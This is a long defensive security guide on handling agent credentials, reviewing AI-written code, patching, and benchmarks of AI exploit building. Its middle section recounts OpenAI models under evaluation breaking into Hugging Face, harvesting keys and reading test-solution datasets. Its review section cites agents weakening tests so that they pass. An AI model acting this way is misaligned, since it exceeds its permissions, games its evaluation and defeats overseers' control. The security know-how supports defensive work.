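The survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) finds that agent software still handles secrets without standard practices. The table compares five ways to handle the invoice service's model key, assuming the attacker can already run code as the service.

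| Arrangement | What the attacker obtains | Where and for how long it works |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Key in an environment variable | The key | Anywhere, until somebody replaces it |
| Key in a mounted file | The key | Anywhere, until somebody replaces it |
| Key fetched from a vault at run time | The key, and any other key the vault will give the service | Anywhere, until somebody replaces it |
| Short-lived, narrow token | A token for a few operations | Anywhere, until it expires, but an attacker who is still inside can get another |
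| Credential broker | No key, only the ability to send requests through the broker | Only from inside the sandbox, for as long as the attacker stays there |

Environment variables are convenient but leak easily. The attackers on Sysdig's Langflow honeypots copied them within about a day of the advisory. Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* warns that every program the service starts inherits them, so the tool that converts scanned bills would receive the repository token. Delinea's *Every credential was a read* (2026) adds that environment variables have no access control, expiry date or record of who has read them. An attacker may not need to run code to read them, because Linux presents a program's environment as a file, and a bug that reveals local files can expose it.

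The operator can choose which user accounts may open a mounted file, and helper programs don't automatically inherit its contents. This protects the key from other programs but not from an attacker who has taken over the service. Operators also lose track of such files. An audit in *Caging the Agents* found credentials scattered across shell start-up files, workspace settings and configuration files that every user on the machine could read.

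According to *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026), both arrangements are weak because the agent can reveal the credential as well as use it.

A vault is a separate server that stores secrets in encrypted form and gives them to programs that identify themselves. It keeps keys out of the source code and gives the operator one place to replace them. A vault keeps a key from the agent only if another program fetches the key and uses it. The survey's claim that vault storage never directly exposes credentials to the agent holds only in that case. If the invoice service fetches the key, the attacker can read it from the service's memory. The attacker's code can also identify itself to the vault as the service and request the key again. Kaspersky warns that an attacker can still gain broad access through a vault if the compromised account has too many permissions.

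One way to set up the fourth arrangement is to use a vault that never gives out the long-lived key and only issues temporary credentials based on it. Tailscale, which makes private-network software, recommends this but says such vaults are a lot of work to set up and maintain, so people often don't bother. Claude Cowork's session token is also temporary. It carries fewer rights than the user has, and Anthropic can revoke it without affecting the user's own login.

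### How much a short lifetime helps

If an attacker steals a credential at a random moment in its lifetime, half of that lifetime remains on average. That is 45 days for a 90-day key, 2,160 times as long as the 30 minutes for a one-hour token.

This calculation assumes that the attacker steals one credential and leaves. An attacker who stays inside the service can keep obtaining new credentials, because the service has to obtain them to do its work. Access then lasts as long as the attacker stays, plus the time left on the last credential.

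| Case | 90-day key | One-hour token | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The attacker steals one credential and leaves | 1,080 hours | 0.5 hours | 2,160 |
| The attacker stays for 60 hours and takes every new credential | 1,140 hours | 60.5 hours | About 19 |

Both rows give averages and assume that nobody revokes the credential early. Short lifetimes are well worth having even in the second row. They mostly limit what the attacker can do after losing access to the service. Once an operator has removed the attacker, they don't have to find every stolen token, because the tokens expire within the hour.

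For the database, a token's scope matters more than its lifetime. If each of the 200 firms has 500 invoices, an attacker with a half-hour token who looks up 100 invoices a second can copy all 100,000 in about 17 minutes. A token that gives access to only one firm's records would limit the theft to 500 invoices, even if it lasted all day.

### One request through a broker

A credential broker is a service outside the sandbox that adds a secret to approved requests, so the program inside never holds the secret. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes one such broker, a Git proxy used by Claude Code on the web, which runs each session in a cloud sandbox.

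When Claude has finished a change and wants to publish it, the request takes the following route.

1. Git, running inside the sandbox, sends the change to the proxy with a credential that Anthropic created for this purpose. The credential's scope is limited, and it identifies the sandbox to the proxy.
2. The proxy verifies the credential.
3. The proxy examines the request. For example, it checks that the change is going to the configured branch, which is a separate line of work within a repository.
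4. The proxy attaches the real authentication token and sends the request to GitHub.

An attacker who takes over the sandbox finds only the limited credential. They can use it to publish changes to the session's branch through the proxy, which rejects changes to any other branch. They could still put hostile code on the permitted branch and hope that somebody merges it into the main program.

*aiAuthZ* (2026) proposes a more general broker. The agent writes a placeholder, such as the name of a key, where the secret should go, and the broker replaces it with the secret only after deciding to allow the call.

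A broker controls only the requests that go through it, and many agents have built-in tools that can contact the internet directly. *aiAuthZ* offers three remedies, from weakest to strongest. The first is a program that searches the agent's configuration for overlapping tools and reports any it finds as errors. The second is a network that lets traffic out only through the broker. The third is to keep every secret on the broker, so that a tool that bypasses the broker has no credentials to use. It seems better to combine the last two than to rank them, because an attacker who bypasses the broker without credentials can still send customers' invoices to an outside address, and only the network rule prevents that.

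*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) tested a broker with 16 checks from inside the sandbox, all with the expected result. None of the sandbox's 20 environment variables contained a recognisable credential, and none of the 12 usual credential files the test looked for existed. A request prepared for GitHub contained no credential while in the program's memory. When the program sent such a request, however, GitHub treated it as coming from a logged-in user, so the broker must have added the key on the way.

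### What an attacker can still do through a broker

These checks are good evidence that a program inside the sandbox can't easily find the key, but they don't show what an attacker could do by sending requests. *Caging the Agents*, which places a broker beside each agent, acknowledges that an attacker who takes over the agent can also use the broker's interface. If the invoice service had a broker that added the database password to any query, the broker would be a confused deputy, and the attacker could copy every firm's records without seeing the password.

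The most useful remedy is to restrict the broker to narrow operations. In CapSeal, designed by Jin and colleagues, the agent receives permission for a particular action instead of a key. Web requests must fit a fixed format, and the broker carries out any commands on remote servers. Each permission is tied to a session, so an attacker can't record a request and replay it elsewhere. CapSeal is a prototype, and the paper describes a plan for testing it against prompt injection and tool misuse.

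For the invoice service, the broker could offer a single operation that returns one invoice belonging to the logged-in user's firm. The broker must not rely on the service to identify that firm, since the attacker controls the service. A separate login system could give each user a signed token, which the service would pass on and the broker would verify. An attacker inside the service could then read only the invoices of firms whose staff visited while the attacker was there. The broker would also make up for the service's missing ownership check, because it would check ownership itself.

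Rate limits slow down any abuse that the narrow operations still permit. Suppose customers normally open 10,000 invoices a day and the broker allows 20,000. If that were the broker's only restriction, an attacker would need five days to copy all 100,000 invoices, instead of 17 minutes. That gives the company time to notice, but the attacker can take the most valuable invoices first, and a strict limit may block customers on a busy day at the end of the month. *Caging the Agents* also limits the size of each request and the addresses its broker will forward requests to.

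The broker can also check the contents of a request. Anthropic's Git proxy checks the branch name, and the Cowork proxy rejects any key other than the session's own. In requests to the model provider, the invoice service's broker could allow only the model that reads bills and limit the length of each answer. An attacker could still have bills read at the company's expense, up to the rate limit.

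*Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes a different way to prevent copying, which is to keep an agent's keys in hardware that can use them but will not release them, like the passkeys used to log in to websites. An attacker who controls the agent could presumably still ask the hardware to use a key, so the design faces the same problem as a broker. It therefore adds limits that a person has signed and can require a person to approve individual actions. Approvals would have to be rare to be useful, given how readily Claude Code's users approved requests. The hardware can also be a practical obstacle. Tailscale can bind its network keys to a computer's security chip, but had to turn this off by default on Linux and Windows because of problems with some users' machines.

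A broker is also a valuable target because it holds the secrets of every program that depends on it. Its own permissions therefore need to be narrow. An internal access broker at Hugging Face had permissions that were too broad.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

When a user uploads a dataset to Hugging Face, a worker program reads the dataset's configuration and processes the files. Between 9 and 13 July 2026, an attacker, which turned out to be a set of OpenAI models under evaluation, used this worker to enter Hugging Face's internal systems.

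Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reproduces the company's summary of two flaws in the configuration loader. The first let a dataset make the worker return the contents of the worker's local files, including its source code and its environment, which contained secrets and tokens. The second was a template injection, the same type of bug as the invoice service's layout bug, and let the attacker run code.

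Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described both flaws as ways to execute code. The security company Elastic notes that Hugging Face's technical timeline of 27 July, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), corrected this. Under the corrected account, the first secrets leaked before the attacker had run any code on the worker. An allowlist of web addresses had blocked earlier attempts to make the worker fetch credentials over the network, but it did not apply to local files.

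Delinea's analysis follows the credentials from there.

| Credential | Where the attacker found it | What it opened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A database password with no expiry date | The worker's environment | An internal database for the dataset service |
| The host machine's temporary cloud credentials | A cloud service that the worker could contact | The cluster, with the machine's identity |
| 136 keys | A single stored object in the cluster | Many systems, including the next two |
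| A key for the private network | Among the 136 | 181 new devices on the network |
| The access broker's credential | Among the 136 | Administrator rights on two clusters within a second, and later on others |

Hugging Face had given the broker one credential with full administrator rights on all its clusters, so anyone who held it could control them all. No one could tell from the logs which cluster's copy the attacker had used. The private-network key was reusable, and it admitted 181 devices. A single-use key, which Kaspersky recommends for adding devices, would have admitted only one.

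Short token lifetimes gave limited protection because the attacker could create new tokens. It used the cluster's token service to create tokens that were valid for 24 hours, and it stole a signing key that let it issue valid identity tokens at any time. Hugging Face replaced the signing key, and investigators saw the forged tokens used only to read the attacker's own private datasets. Delinea suggests that programs send data to a signing service instead of holding the signing key themselves.

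Delinea counts ten of the attack's twelve steps as reads. That count seems too high, since it includes running code and several uses of keys the attacker already had. Delinea's claim that none of the steps required the attacker to defeat a login check is better supported.

According to Kaspersky, the worker in this intrusion ran without a sandbox or adequate isolation, and the attacker gained full control of the machine it ran on. Stronger isolation might well have protected the 136 keys, because the attacker needed that control to read them. It would not have protected the database password, which was in the worker's own environment.

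Hugging Face's narrow permissions limited the damage. The machine's cloud account could not change cloud resources, so every attempt failed, although the attacker had sent these requests in a test mode that changes nothing. The system also refused 84 operations on stored credentials and cluster keys. The main production database accepted connections only from listed addresses, and the attacker never reached it. Hugging Face found no changes and no sign of bulk copying in the database the attacker did enter. The only customer content the attacker accessed was five datasets that appeared to contain challenges and solutions for the test the models were taking. The attacker also read some operational records of search queries.

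Tailscale, whose network key was among the 136, says that Hugging Face had neither a vault that issued short-lived credentials nor a proxy that inserted them. It claims that its own proxy, fully deployed, would have kept the attacker from reading the keys. Tailscale and Delinea both sell such products, so they have an interest in this conclusion. The claim is still plausible, because a program that never receives a key can't reveal it. But a proxy with the access broker's permissions would have let the attacker do much the same things by sending requests through it.

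Rate limits would have caught only some of this. A limit on new devices should have stopped the network key well before the 181st device. But the attacker did most of the damage with few requests. Of the roughly 17,600 actions investigators recovered, only 271 belonged to the phases that reached the internal systems.

A check on where each request came from might have helped more. The attacker used the machine's cloud credentials from two outside hosting companies, and used the network key mostly from a sandbox on a third party's servers. The credentials were valid, and nothing rejected the requests for coming from the wrong places. Hugging Face has since promised to enforce network origins more tightly and to provide tools that flag tokens used from unexpected places. For the invoice service, the model provider could accept the key only from the company's own address, if it offers that setting.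 A thief could still copy the key, but could use it only from inside the company's network.

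## Finding the bugs by code review and testing

The sandbox, the egress allowlist and the credential broker all leave the bugs in the invoice service's code. A reviewer can remove those bugs before the service runs by comparing the code with the rules it should enforce, such as that firms may not read each other's invoices.

### A review of the invoice service

GitHub's *How to scan for vulnerabilities* describes an open-source tool that leads a language model through a security review in stages. The stages suit a human reviewer too. With a search for variants and some tests added at the end, they give this procedure for the invoice service:

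1. Write down what each kind of user may do. For example, clerks may view their own firm's invoices, and only managers may approve bills.
2. List the entry points, meaning every place where outside input comes in. These include web routes and scheduled jobs, and also the text of scanned bills, since a language model reads it.
3. Trace each input to the place where the service uses it. The reviewer looks for functions that run code, build shell commands, load saved objects or open files.
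4. Check authorisation on every route. The reviewer finds the lines that decide who may use the route and which records they may touch.
5. Search the rest of the code for other instances of each flaw.
6. Repair the flaws, and add a test for each one that fails on the old code.

The first step also prevents false alarms. Running a user's code is a serious flaw in the invoice service, but Langflow's visual editor is designed to do it.

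Suppose the review turns up the following.

| Route | What the visitor controls | Where it goes | Flaw |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| View an invoice | Invoice number | Database query | No ownership check |
| Download an invoice as a PDF | Invoice number | Database query | No ownership check |
| Upload a scanned bill | The file and its name | Shell command that converts the file | The name can add a second command |
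| Upload a layout | Template text | Template engine | The template can run code |
| Approve a bill | Bill number | Database update | Checks the firm but not the manager's role |
| Pay from the balance | Amount | Balance check, then deduction | Two simultaneous payments can both pass the check |

The reviewer found the PDF flaw in step 5 by searching for every other query that fetches an invoice by its number alone. The agent can then replace these queries with one shared function that requires the visitor's firm, which makes it harder for a new route to omit the check. A similar search for routes to Python's exec function might have caught Langflow's second flaw.

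Variants of a bug also turn up in other companies' programs. GitHub's tool found that any logged-in customer of WooCommerce, a program for running online shops, could view guests' orders, including names and addresses. GitHub's team then checked other shop software and found similar flaws in three more programs.

GitHub uses separate sessions to suggest possible flaws and to check for them. In the first, GitHub tells the model to suggest the types of flaw that each component might have, but not to investigate them. The second session has no memory of the first and treats the suggestions as unverified. For each flaw it reports, the model must give the file and line and describe a realistic attack. GitHub also tells it that finding nothing is acceptable.

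### What each method finds and misses

| Method | Finds well | Tends to miss | Why logic bugs are hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human review | Broken rules that the reviewer is looking for | Flaws outside her task, or in code she skims | She must know the rule and apply it to every route |
| Static analysis | Paths from an input to a dangerous function | Rules specific to one application | A missing check leaves no dangerous function to match |
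| Fuzzing | Crashes and memory errors | Wrong results that cause no crash | Showing the wrong firm's invoice looks like success |
| Authorisation tests | Violations of any rule on the list | Routes and rules that nobody listed | Somebody has to write each rule as a test |
| Review by AI models | Many types of flaw, including some that span several files | Routes the model never examines | The model may have to guess the rule from faulty code |

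Human reviewers do much better when they are told what to look for. *Less is More* (2022) gave developers code with two planted flaws. Without security instructions, 3% found the first flaw and 21% found the second. Among 117 developers who received instructions, some with a checklist, about 46% found the first and about 62% found the second. *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022) describes an earlier experiment in which developers often missed a common, easy flaw until they learned that the code contained a vulnerability. A reviewer of the invoice service should therefore start with a specific question, such as whose invoices a route may return.

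Static analysis tools examine code without running it. They can trace an uploaded file's name to a shell command, but GitHub points out that they usually lack information about what an ordinary user should be able to do. A developer can supply some of this information with a custom rule, for example that every query for invoices must include a firm.

A fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of random or altered inputs and watches for failures. It could well find the malformed scan that crashes the bill reader. It is much less useful for flaws with no visible symptom. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Firefox case in which a run went through code containing a race without triggering the memory checker. Only a comparison with the later fix revealed the missing synchronisation. Developers can extend a fuzzer to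 logic bugs if they can state the rule as a check, such as raising an alarm whenever a page contains another firm's invoice.

Authorisation tests do this systematically. If the service has 30 routes, the engineer could try each one as a visitor without a login, a clerk at the right firm, a manager at the right firm and a clerk at another firm. That makes 120 tests, which a computer can run after every change. They would catch the missing ownership checks and the missing role check. The race needs a separate test that sends two payments at once, and even that test may pass by luck while the bug is still there.

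The agent should not be the only author of these tests. The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, warns that agents sometimes get a test suite to pass by deleting or weakening the failing tests, or by rewriting them to expect the faulty behaviour. It recommends writing authorisation tests by hand.

### Detection and false alarms in AI review

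AI code review produced many false positives in 2025. In *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex*, Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, ran both agents on 11 open-source Python web applications and checked more than 400 findings by hand. Only 14% of Claude Code's findings and 18% of Codex's were real. Claude Code was more accurate on missing ownership checks (13 of 59 findings were real) than on SQL injection (2 of 38), where it had to follow data through several files.

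GitHub's staged review produced fewer mistakes. Across 40 repositories, mostly web applications with many users, the model flagged 1,003 possible issues and classified 139 as vulnerabilities. After removing duplicates, the team checked 91 by hand. It rejected 20 (22%) as false and another 52 (57%) as too minor to report, which left 19. One of the flaws the tool has found let anyone log in to some installations of the chat program Rocket.Chat with any password. The program started the password check but didn't wait for the result, and treated the unfinished check as a success.

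These figures cover only what a tool reports, not the flaws it misses. Measuring missed flaws requires code with known flaws. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (2026) used four codebases with 144 known cases of missing or inadequate ownership checks. Models with a standard prompt found 7% to 38% of them, and 11% to 32% of their reports were false. Claude Mythos, which Semgrep could run only in Anthropic's own security tool, found 20 of the 144. That tool searches for many kinds of flaw at once, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

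The software around a model made a bigger difference than the choice of model. GPT-5.6 Sol found 6.5 times as many flaws with the best of three setups as with the worst, and Semgrep's own product reached 72%. Semgrep's *3.5x more true positives* (2026) gives a plausible reason. A model exploring a repository on its own may miss up to 90% of the endpoints, while static analysis can list them all and pass them to the model one at a time. In that test, Claude Opus 4.8 found 12.6% of the flaws alone and 43.5% with static analysis, while the share of its reports that were correct barely changed.

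Semgrep is testing its own product, so its ranking needs independent confirmation. Its numbers also vary. Semgrep's *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results at a fraction of the cost* reports that Claude Opus 5 found 58.8% of the flaws, against 38.2% in the Mythos comparison, although GPT-5.6 Luna's results are the same in both. But the advice to list every route first doesn't depend on the exact figures, and it matches step 2 of the review above.

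Yang and colleagues tested a task closer to everyday code review. They collected 265 real changes that had introduced a vulnerability into programs such as Firefox and OpenSSL, and gave each change to an agent along with the rest of the code. A report counted only if it explained the actual cause. Eight models each found between 32.5% and 78.1% of the flaws. In 68% of the misses, the agent reported a problem in the right file but gave the wrong explanation, which could lead a developer to fix the wrong thing.

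On average, the models found 51.5% of logic errors and 73.1% of memory errors. GitHub, however, considers language models particularly good at finding logic bugs. The two results may be compatible, because GitHub is comparing models with traditional tools, which find almost no such bugs, and it doesn't know how many its model missed. Yang and colleagues also studied systems code in C, C++ and Rust, where a logic error may have little in common with a missing ownership check.

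Flaws that involve a lot of code are harder to find. Yang and colleagues' models found 69.6% of flaws whose cause lay in one file, but only 38.5% of those that involved five or more files. In *VulnGym*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked agents to trace known vulnerabilities from where input enters to where the damage occurs. Even with a description of the vulnerability, the best combination of agent and model located only 7 of the 31 with the longest paths. The test included only open-weight models, and an answer had to be within five lines of the right place at both ends.

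*The state of AI for security*, from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, examines false alarms. AWS wrote pairs of code samples in which both look dangerous but only one is exploitable. When asked directly whether the samples were vulnerable, 12 models caught at least 95% of the vulnerable ones but also flagged 41% to 99% of the safe ones. When AWS required proof that an attack would work, false alarms fell, but the models missed 7% to 44% of the real flaws.

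| Evaluation | Sample | Real flaws found | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Semgrep, 2025 | Over 400 findings in 11 web applications | Not measured | 82–86% of reports |
| GitHub | 91 findings in 40 repositories | Not measured | 22% of reports |
| Semgrep, August 2026 | 144 ownership flaws in four codebases | 7–38% (72% with Semgrep's product) | 11–32% of reports, without Semgrep's product |
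| Yang and colleagues | 265 changes that introduced a flaw | 33–78% | Not measured |
| AWS, direct question | 9,695 samples, about half of them safe | 95–100% | 41–99% of safe samples |
| AWS, proof required | The same samples | 56–93% | 10–64% of safe samples |

The last column mixes two measures, because AWS counts the share of safe code that a model flags. The difference matters when flaws are rare. Suppose 5 of a program's 100 routes are vulnerable. At the rates AWS measured for Claude Opus 5 with a direct question, the model would flag about 44 routes, only 5 of them vulnerable. With proof required, it would flag about 28 routes, including 4 of the 5 vulnerable ones. An ordinary program would probably produce fewer false alarms, since AWS kept only samples that had fooled strong models. AWS also gave the models a single attempt and no tools.

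AWS also counted a report as false if a network rule outside the code would have blocked the attack. A developer might still want to know about such a flaw, because somebody could later change the rule.

### The laboratories' own results

Anthropic has by far the largest programme with published results. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) listed 37,966 possible vulnerabilities that its models had found in open-source software. Outside security firms had checked 6,376 of them and confirmed 94.2% of those. Anthropic reports that in an earlier batch of 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical in severity, 90.6% were real but only 62.4% deserved the rating.

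The 94.2% figure may not apply to the unchecked findings, because Anthropic sends the most serious ones for review first. The figure also includes real bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* adds that models do best on software like the popular open-source projects they trained on. The invoice service is private and has only one installation, so models may do worse on it.

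AI systems can also write the fixes. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI in vulnerability research, reports that OpenAI's Defense Factory, a service for selected partners, had to roll back only 0.53% of its fixes. This low rate suggests the fixes rarely broke anything, but it is weaker evidence that they removed the flaws, because an incomplete fix may cause no complaints. In another programme, open-source maintainers accepted 69% of the patches. On a benchmark of real vulnerabilities, the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Flash fixed 80%, close to the 81% to 84% for two OpenAI models.

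### Models that review their own code

The agent wrote the invoice service, so it might miss its own mistakes when it reviews the code. *Broken by Default* (2026) tested this with 89 programs written by several models, each with a vulnerability that the researchers had proved mathematically. The models reviewed their own programs and recognised 70 of the 89 (78.7%) as vulnerable. This fits Kabanov's observation that models often know the right defence and leave it out. But the test included no safe programs, so it doesn't measure how often the models would have flagged those as vulnerable.

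A second pass is therefore worthwhile, though it doesn't always help. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 had opposite outcomes when they reviewed their own solutions to programming tasks. GPT-5.5 had more room to improve, probably because Opus 4.7 had already checked its work more thoroughly while writing it. Some reviews also broke working code, for instance by tidying up the code for a delicate boundary case.

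*When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) gives mixed evidence on whether a different model would be a better reviewer. It cites findings that models favour their own output, which is a reason to try another one. But it also cites a study of more than 350 models in which, on one set of tests, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. One model's findings in separate reviews overlapped by only 52.2%, so repeating a review with the same model can also turn up new flaws.

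In Yang and colleagues' study, the three best models together found about nine in ten of the 265 flaws, but all eight models missed the same 23. If the models had erred independently, the chance of all eight missing a given flaw would have been about 1 in 5,000, and we would expect no such flaws. More than half of the 23 were logic errors. Some flaws are evidently hard for every current model, so adding reviewers brings diminishing returns.

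For the ownership bug, what the reviewer is told probably matters more than which model does the review, because a second model that reads only the code may not know the rule either. The operator should give the reviewer the written rules from step 1 and start it in a new session that doesn't include the reasoning behind the original code.

### Approving commands and reviewing code

Anthropic found that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of those requests may have been harmless, so the rate alone does not prove that human oversight of agents is hopeless. The decline in users' attention is more worrying than the approval rate.

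Approving a command is a different task from reviewing code. At an approval prompt, the user decides whether one command may run now, while the agent waits. The user can reasonably approve a command that starts the invoice service without learning anything about the ownership check in the code. A code reviewer sees the lines that will handle every future request. No running agent is waiting for her decision, so she has time to compare the code with a written rule and ask a colleague.

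Even so, code review can suffer from the same fatigue. If the agent made 40 changes a day and each took 20 minutes to review carefully, the engineer would need more than 13 hours a day, so she would soon start to skim. OWASP describes a related problem in which reviewers focus on the change they requested and overlook other files the agent has altered, such as tests and build scripts.

Models can do part of the code review. In Yang and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 5.5 found 74% of the flaws at an average cost of $0.44 and 1.4 minutes per change, or about $18 a day for 40 changes. An engineer still has to read each report in full, because the model's first finding identified the flaw in only about half of the cases.

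Open-source maintainers already have this problem. Lbath and colleagues found that maintainers had fixed only 5% to 26% of the reports that various programmes sent them in bulk, compared with 71% within 90 days for OSS-Fuzz, a fuzzing service built into projects' normal workflow. The bugs and projects differ, so the method of reporting may not explain the whole gap. But three software vendors that scanned their own code shipped many times more fixes than before, which suggests that AI review works best when the people who receive the findings can also fix the bugs.

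The objection about volume is therefore correct if it means that people can't read everything. The company can have the engineer review only changes to logins, authorisation, database queries, layouts and build scripts. Automatic tests and AI review can cover the rest, with a rule that no change may delete or weaken a test without her agreement. OWASP also wants a named person to be responsible for every change, but one person would struggle to take real responsibility for 40 changes a day.

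### Code that nobody on the team wrote

The invoice service also depends on packages, which are ready-made software that the agent downloads. They can contain far more code than the service, and they run with the same access to the database password. Few teams can read all that code, so dependency review mostly means checking where a package comes from and what others know about it.

Models sometimes suggest packages that don't exist. Attackers watch for these invented names and publish malicious packages under them, so OWASP recommends checking each package's history before installing it. A package less than 30 days old or with very few downloads is suspicious. The engineer can enforce a minimum age automatically or keep a list of approved packages.

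A model may also recommend a package version that was current during its training but now has known vulnerabilities. Audit tools compare the installed versions with public databases and can block a release if they find a match. An error in a database can make the tools miss a vulnerable version, and some databases for a time listed the wrong Langflow version as safe. The tools also can't detect a flaw that nobody has reported.

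Once the engineer has approved a version, a lockfile can record it so that the next installation doesn't silently fetch another. She should review changes to this file even though they seem routine. Installation scripts need particular care because some packages run commands as soon as the agent installs them, before anyone has reviewed the code that calls the package.

Pinned versions go out of date. According to Lbath and colleagues, projects in one study accepted 65% of automated security updates to their dependencies, and only 3% of the updates broke the build. Most projects nevertheless kept outdated packages. Requiring a minimum age for every new version can make this worse by delaying security fixes. If the requirement applies only to new packages, it offers no protection when an attacker takes over an established one. A reasonable compromise is to delay ordinary updates and let the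 engineer approve urgent security fixes individually.

Anthropic points out that pinning versions, verifying signatures and reading source code address the risk that a package will run hostile code, but not the risk of prompt injection. An agent that reads a package's documentation may find an attacker's instructions there, even if the code is harmless.

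## Patching, detecting exploitation and rebuilding

Even a good review leaves some flaws in place. Once someone publishes or starts exploiting one, the operator has to patch the system before attackers reach it, or detect the attack if they get there first.

Nobody else runs the invoice service, so its own bugs won't appear in a public advisory, and the agent can repair the one installation within hours. But the company has to wait for other people to fix the database, the host's kernel and the packages the service depends on, while attackers read the same advisories as the company.

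### How fast attackers and defenders move

Published figures for the time attackers need to exploit a flaw range from minus 7 days to 80 days, mostly because they measure different things. Lbath and colleagues used CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities and counted only flaws listed within 90 days of their publication. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, used a broader list from his company, VulnCheck, which also includes old flaws that attackers have only recently begun to exploit. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, gives an estimate from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, measured from the patch's release.

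The newest large dataset on patching is in Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, which CyberScoop summarises. The security company Qualys supplied some of the data, and *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) explains how Qualys measured it.

| Source | Clock starts | Clock stops | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lbath and colleagues | CVE record appears | CISA lists the flaw as exploited | Median of 2 to 5 days in every year from 2022 to 2026 |
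| Garrity | CVE record appears | Earliest evidence of an attack | Median of 80 days in the first half of 2026 (120 in 2025) |
| Kutscher | Vendor releases a patch | First observed attack | Mean of about −7 days in 2025 |
| CyberScoop, on Verizon | Organisation detects the flaw | Organisation has fully patched it | Median of 43 days in 2025 (32 the year before) |
| Abbasi | CISA lists the flaw | 28 days later | 35% of cases still open in 2025 (27% in 2024) |

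A few extreme cases can dominate a mean, so Mandiant's negative figure does not show that attackers usually beat the patch by a week. If attackers first used one flaw 200 days before its patch and twenty others 10 days after theirs, the mean would be zero. The share of flaws exploited early is more informative. Garrity found that attackers had used 23% of 495 newly exploited flaws by the day the CVE appeared, and Lbath and colleagues put the share at 24% to 30%. An operator who patches on the day of publication may therefore be too late for roughly a quarter of exploited flaws.

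For the rest, attackers often need days to exploit a flaw, while organisations often need weeks to patch it. Verizon found that organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list, down from 38% a year earlier. Abbasi attributes the decline to the number of cases, which rose from 296 million to 527 million in a year while the median time to close one stayed at 9 days. The 9 days probably refer to single machines, while Verizon's 43 days run until an organisation has fixed all of them. Qualys concludes that only automated patching can close the gap. That conclusion suits its business and is untested by the data, but the volume problem is real. According to Lbath and colleagues, the number of new CVE records more than doubled in 2026, so the 2025 patching figures may already be too optimistic.

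Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that exploited vulnerabilities have overtaken stolen credentials as the most common way into a network, for the first time in the report's 19 years.

Operators don't have to treat every flaw as an emergency. Garrity counted only 1.4 newly exploited flaws for every 100 new CVEs. A recent CISA directive recommends patching within as little as three days when a flaw is already under attack, easy to exploit automatically, severe or exposed to the internet. But an operator who waits for CISA to list a flaw may patch it too late. VulnCheck saw attackers use 61 of the 495 flaws against its decoy servers. CISA had listed only 12 of those, and the other 49 included two flaws in Langflow.

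### How well AI models build exploits

A published fix also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new code to see what the developers changed. Building a working attack from that comparison has traditionally required expertise that few people have, especially for memory errors in large programs.

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) measured how well AI agents turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI's models were taking this test when they broke into Hugging Face. The test has 898 flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 (the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser) and 193 in the Linux kernel. For each one, the agent gets the program's code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, and has two hours to build an attack that runs unauthorized code. To prove success, the agent has to read a secret that only such an attack can reach, and a second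 agent checks that the attack used the intended flaw.

The researchers first switched off standard defences, such as randomising where a program keeps its data in memory. They then reran the successful cases with the defences on.

| Model | Ordinary programs | V8 | Linux kernel | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107, then 25 | 38, then 17 | 12, then 3 | 157, then 45 |
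| GPT-5.5 | 71, then 10 | 27, then 3 | 22, then 8 | 120, then 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38, then 2 | 15, then 0 | 1, then 1 | 54, then 3 |

The defences stopped 71% of Mythos Preview's exploits and 83% of GPT-5.5's. The kernel cases are the most relevant to sandboxes because in those cases the agent started inside a restricted process and had to break out through the kernel, much like an attacker in a container.

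The totals probably understate what the models could do. Some of the 898 flaws may be impossible to exploit, each agent had one attempt, and Mythos Preview was still succeeding on new cases when the researchers extended the time limit to six hours. But the laboratories had switched off their safety filters for the test. With OpenAI's default filters on, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards an exploit.

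A month later, *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's models on recent patches without supplying an input that triggers the flaw. From 18 Firefox patches, Mythos Preview built eight working exploits in about 12 hours, the first in just under an hour. From 21 patches to the Windows kernel, for which it had no source code, it built eight exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. Each of these cost about $2,000 in usage fees. Microsoft's automatic update service typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of devices. The Firefox fixes had been public for a median of 19 days before users could install them, a gap that Langflow's users also faced.

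The Firefox test used only the browser's JavaScript engine, so a real attacker would have had to get through more defences. Anthropic was also testing its own model, though the grading was mechanical enough that this matters less than usual.

A later model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, compared with 17.5% for Mythos Preview in May, although the test conditions may have differed. It scored 100% on an older test, ExploitBench, but 39.0% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes an outside evaluation on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra's success rate on hard challenges was 39%, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and neither model solved any challenges in the top category.

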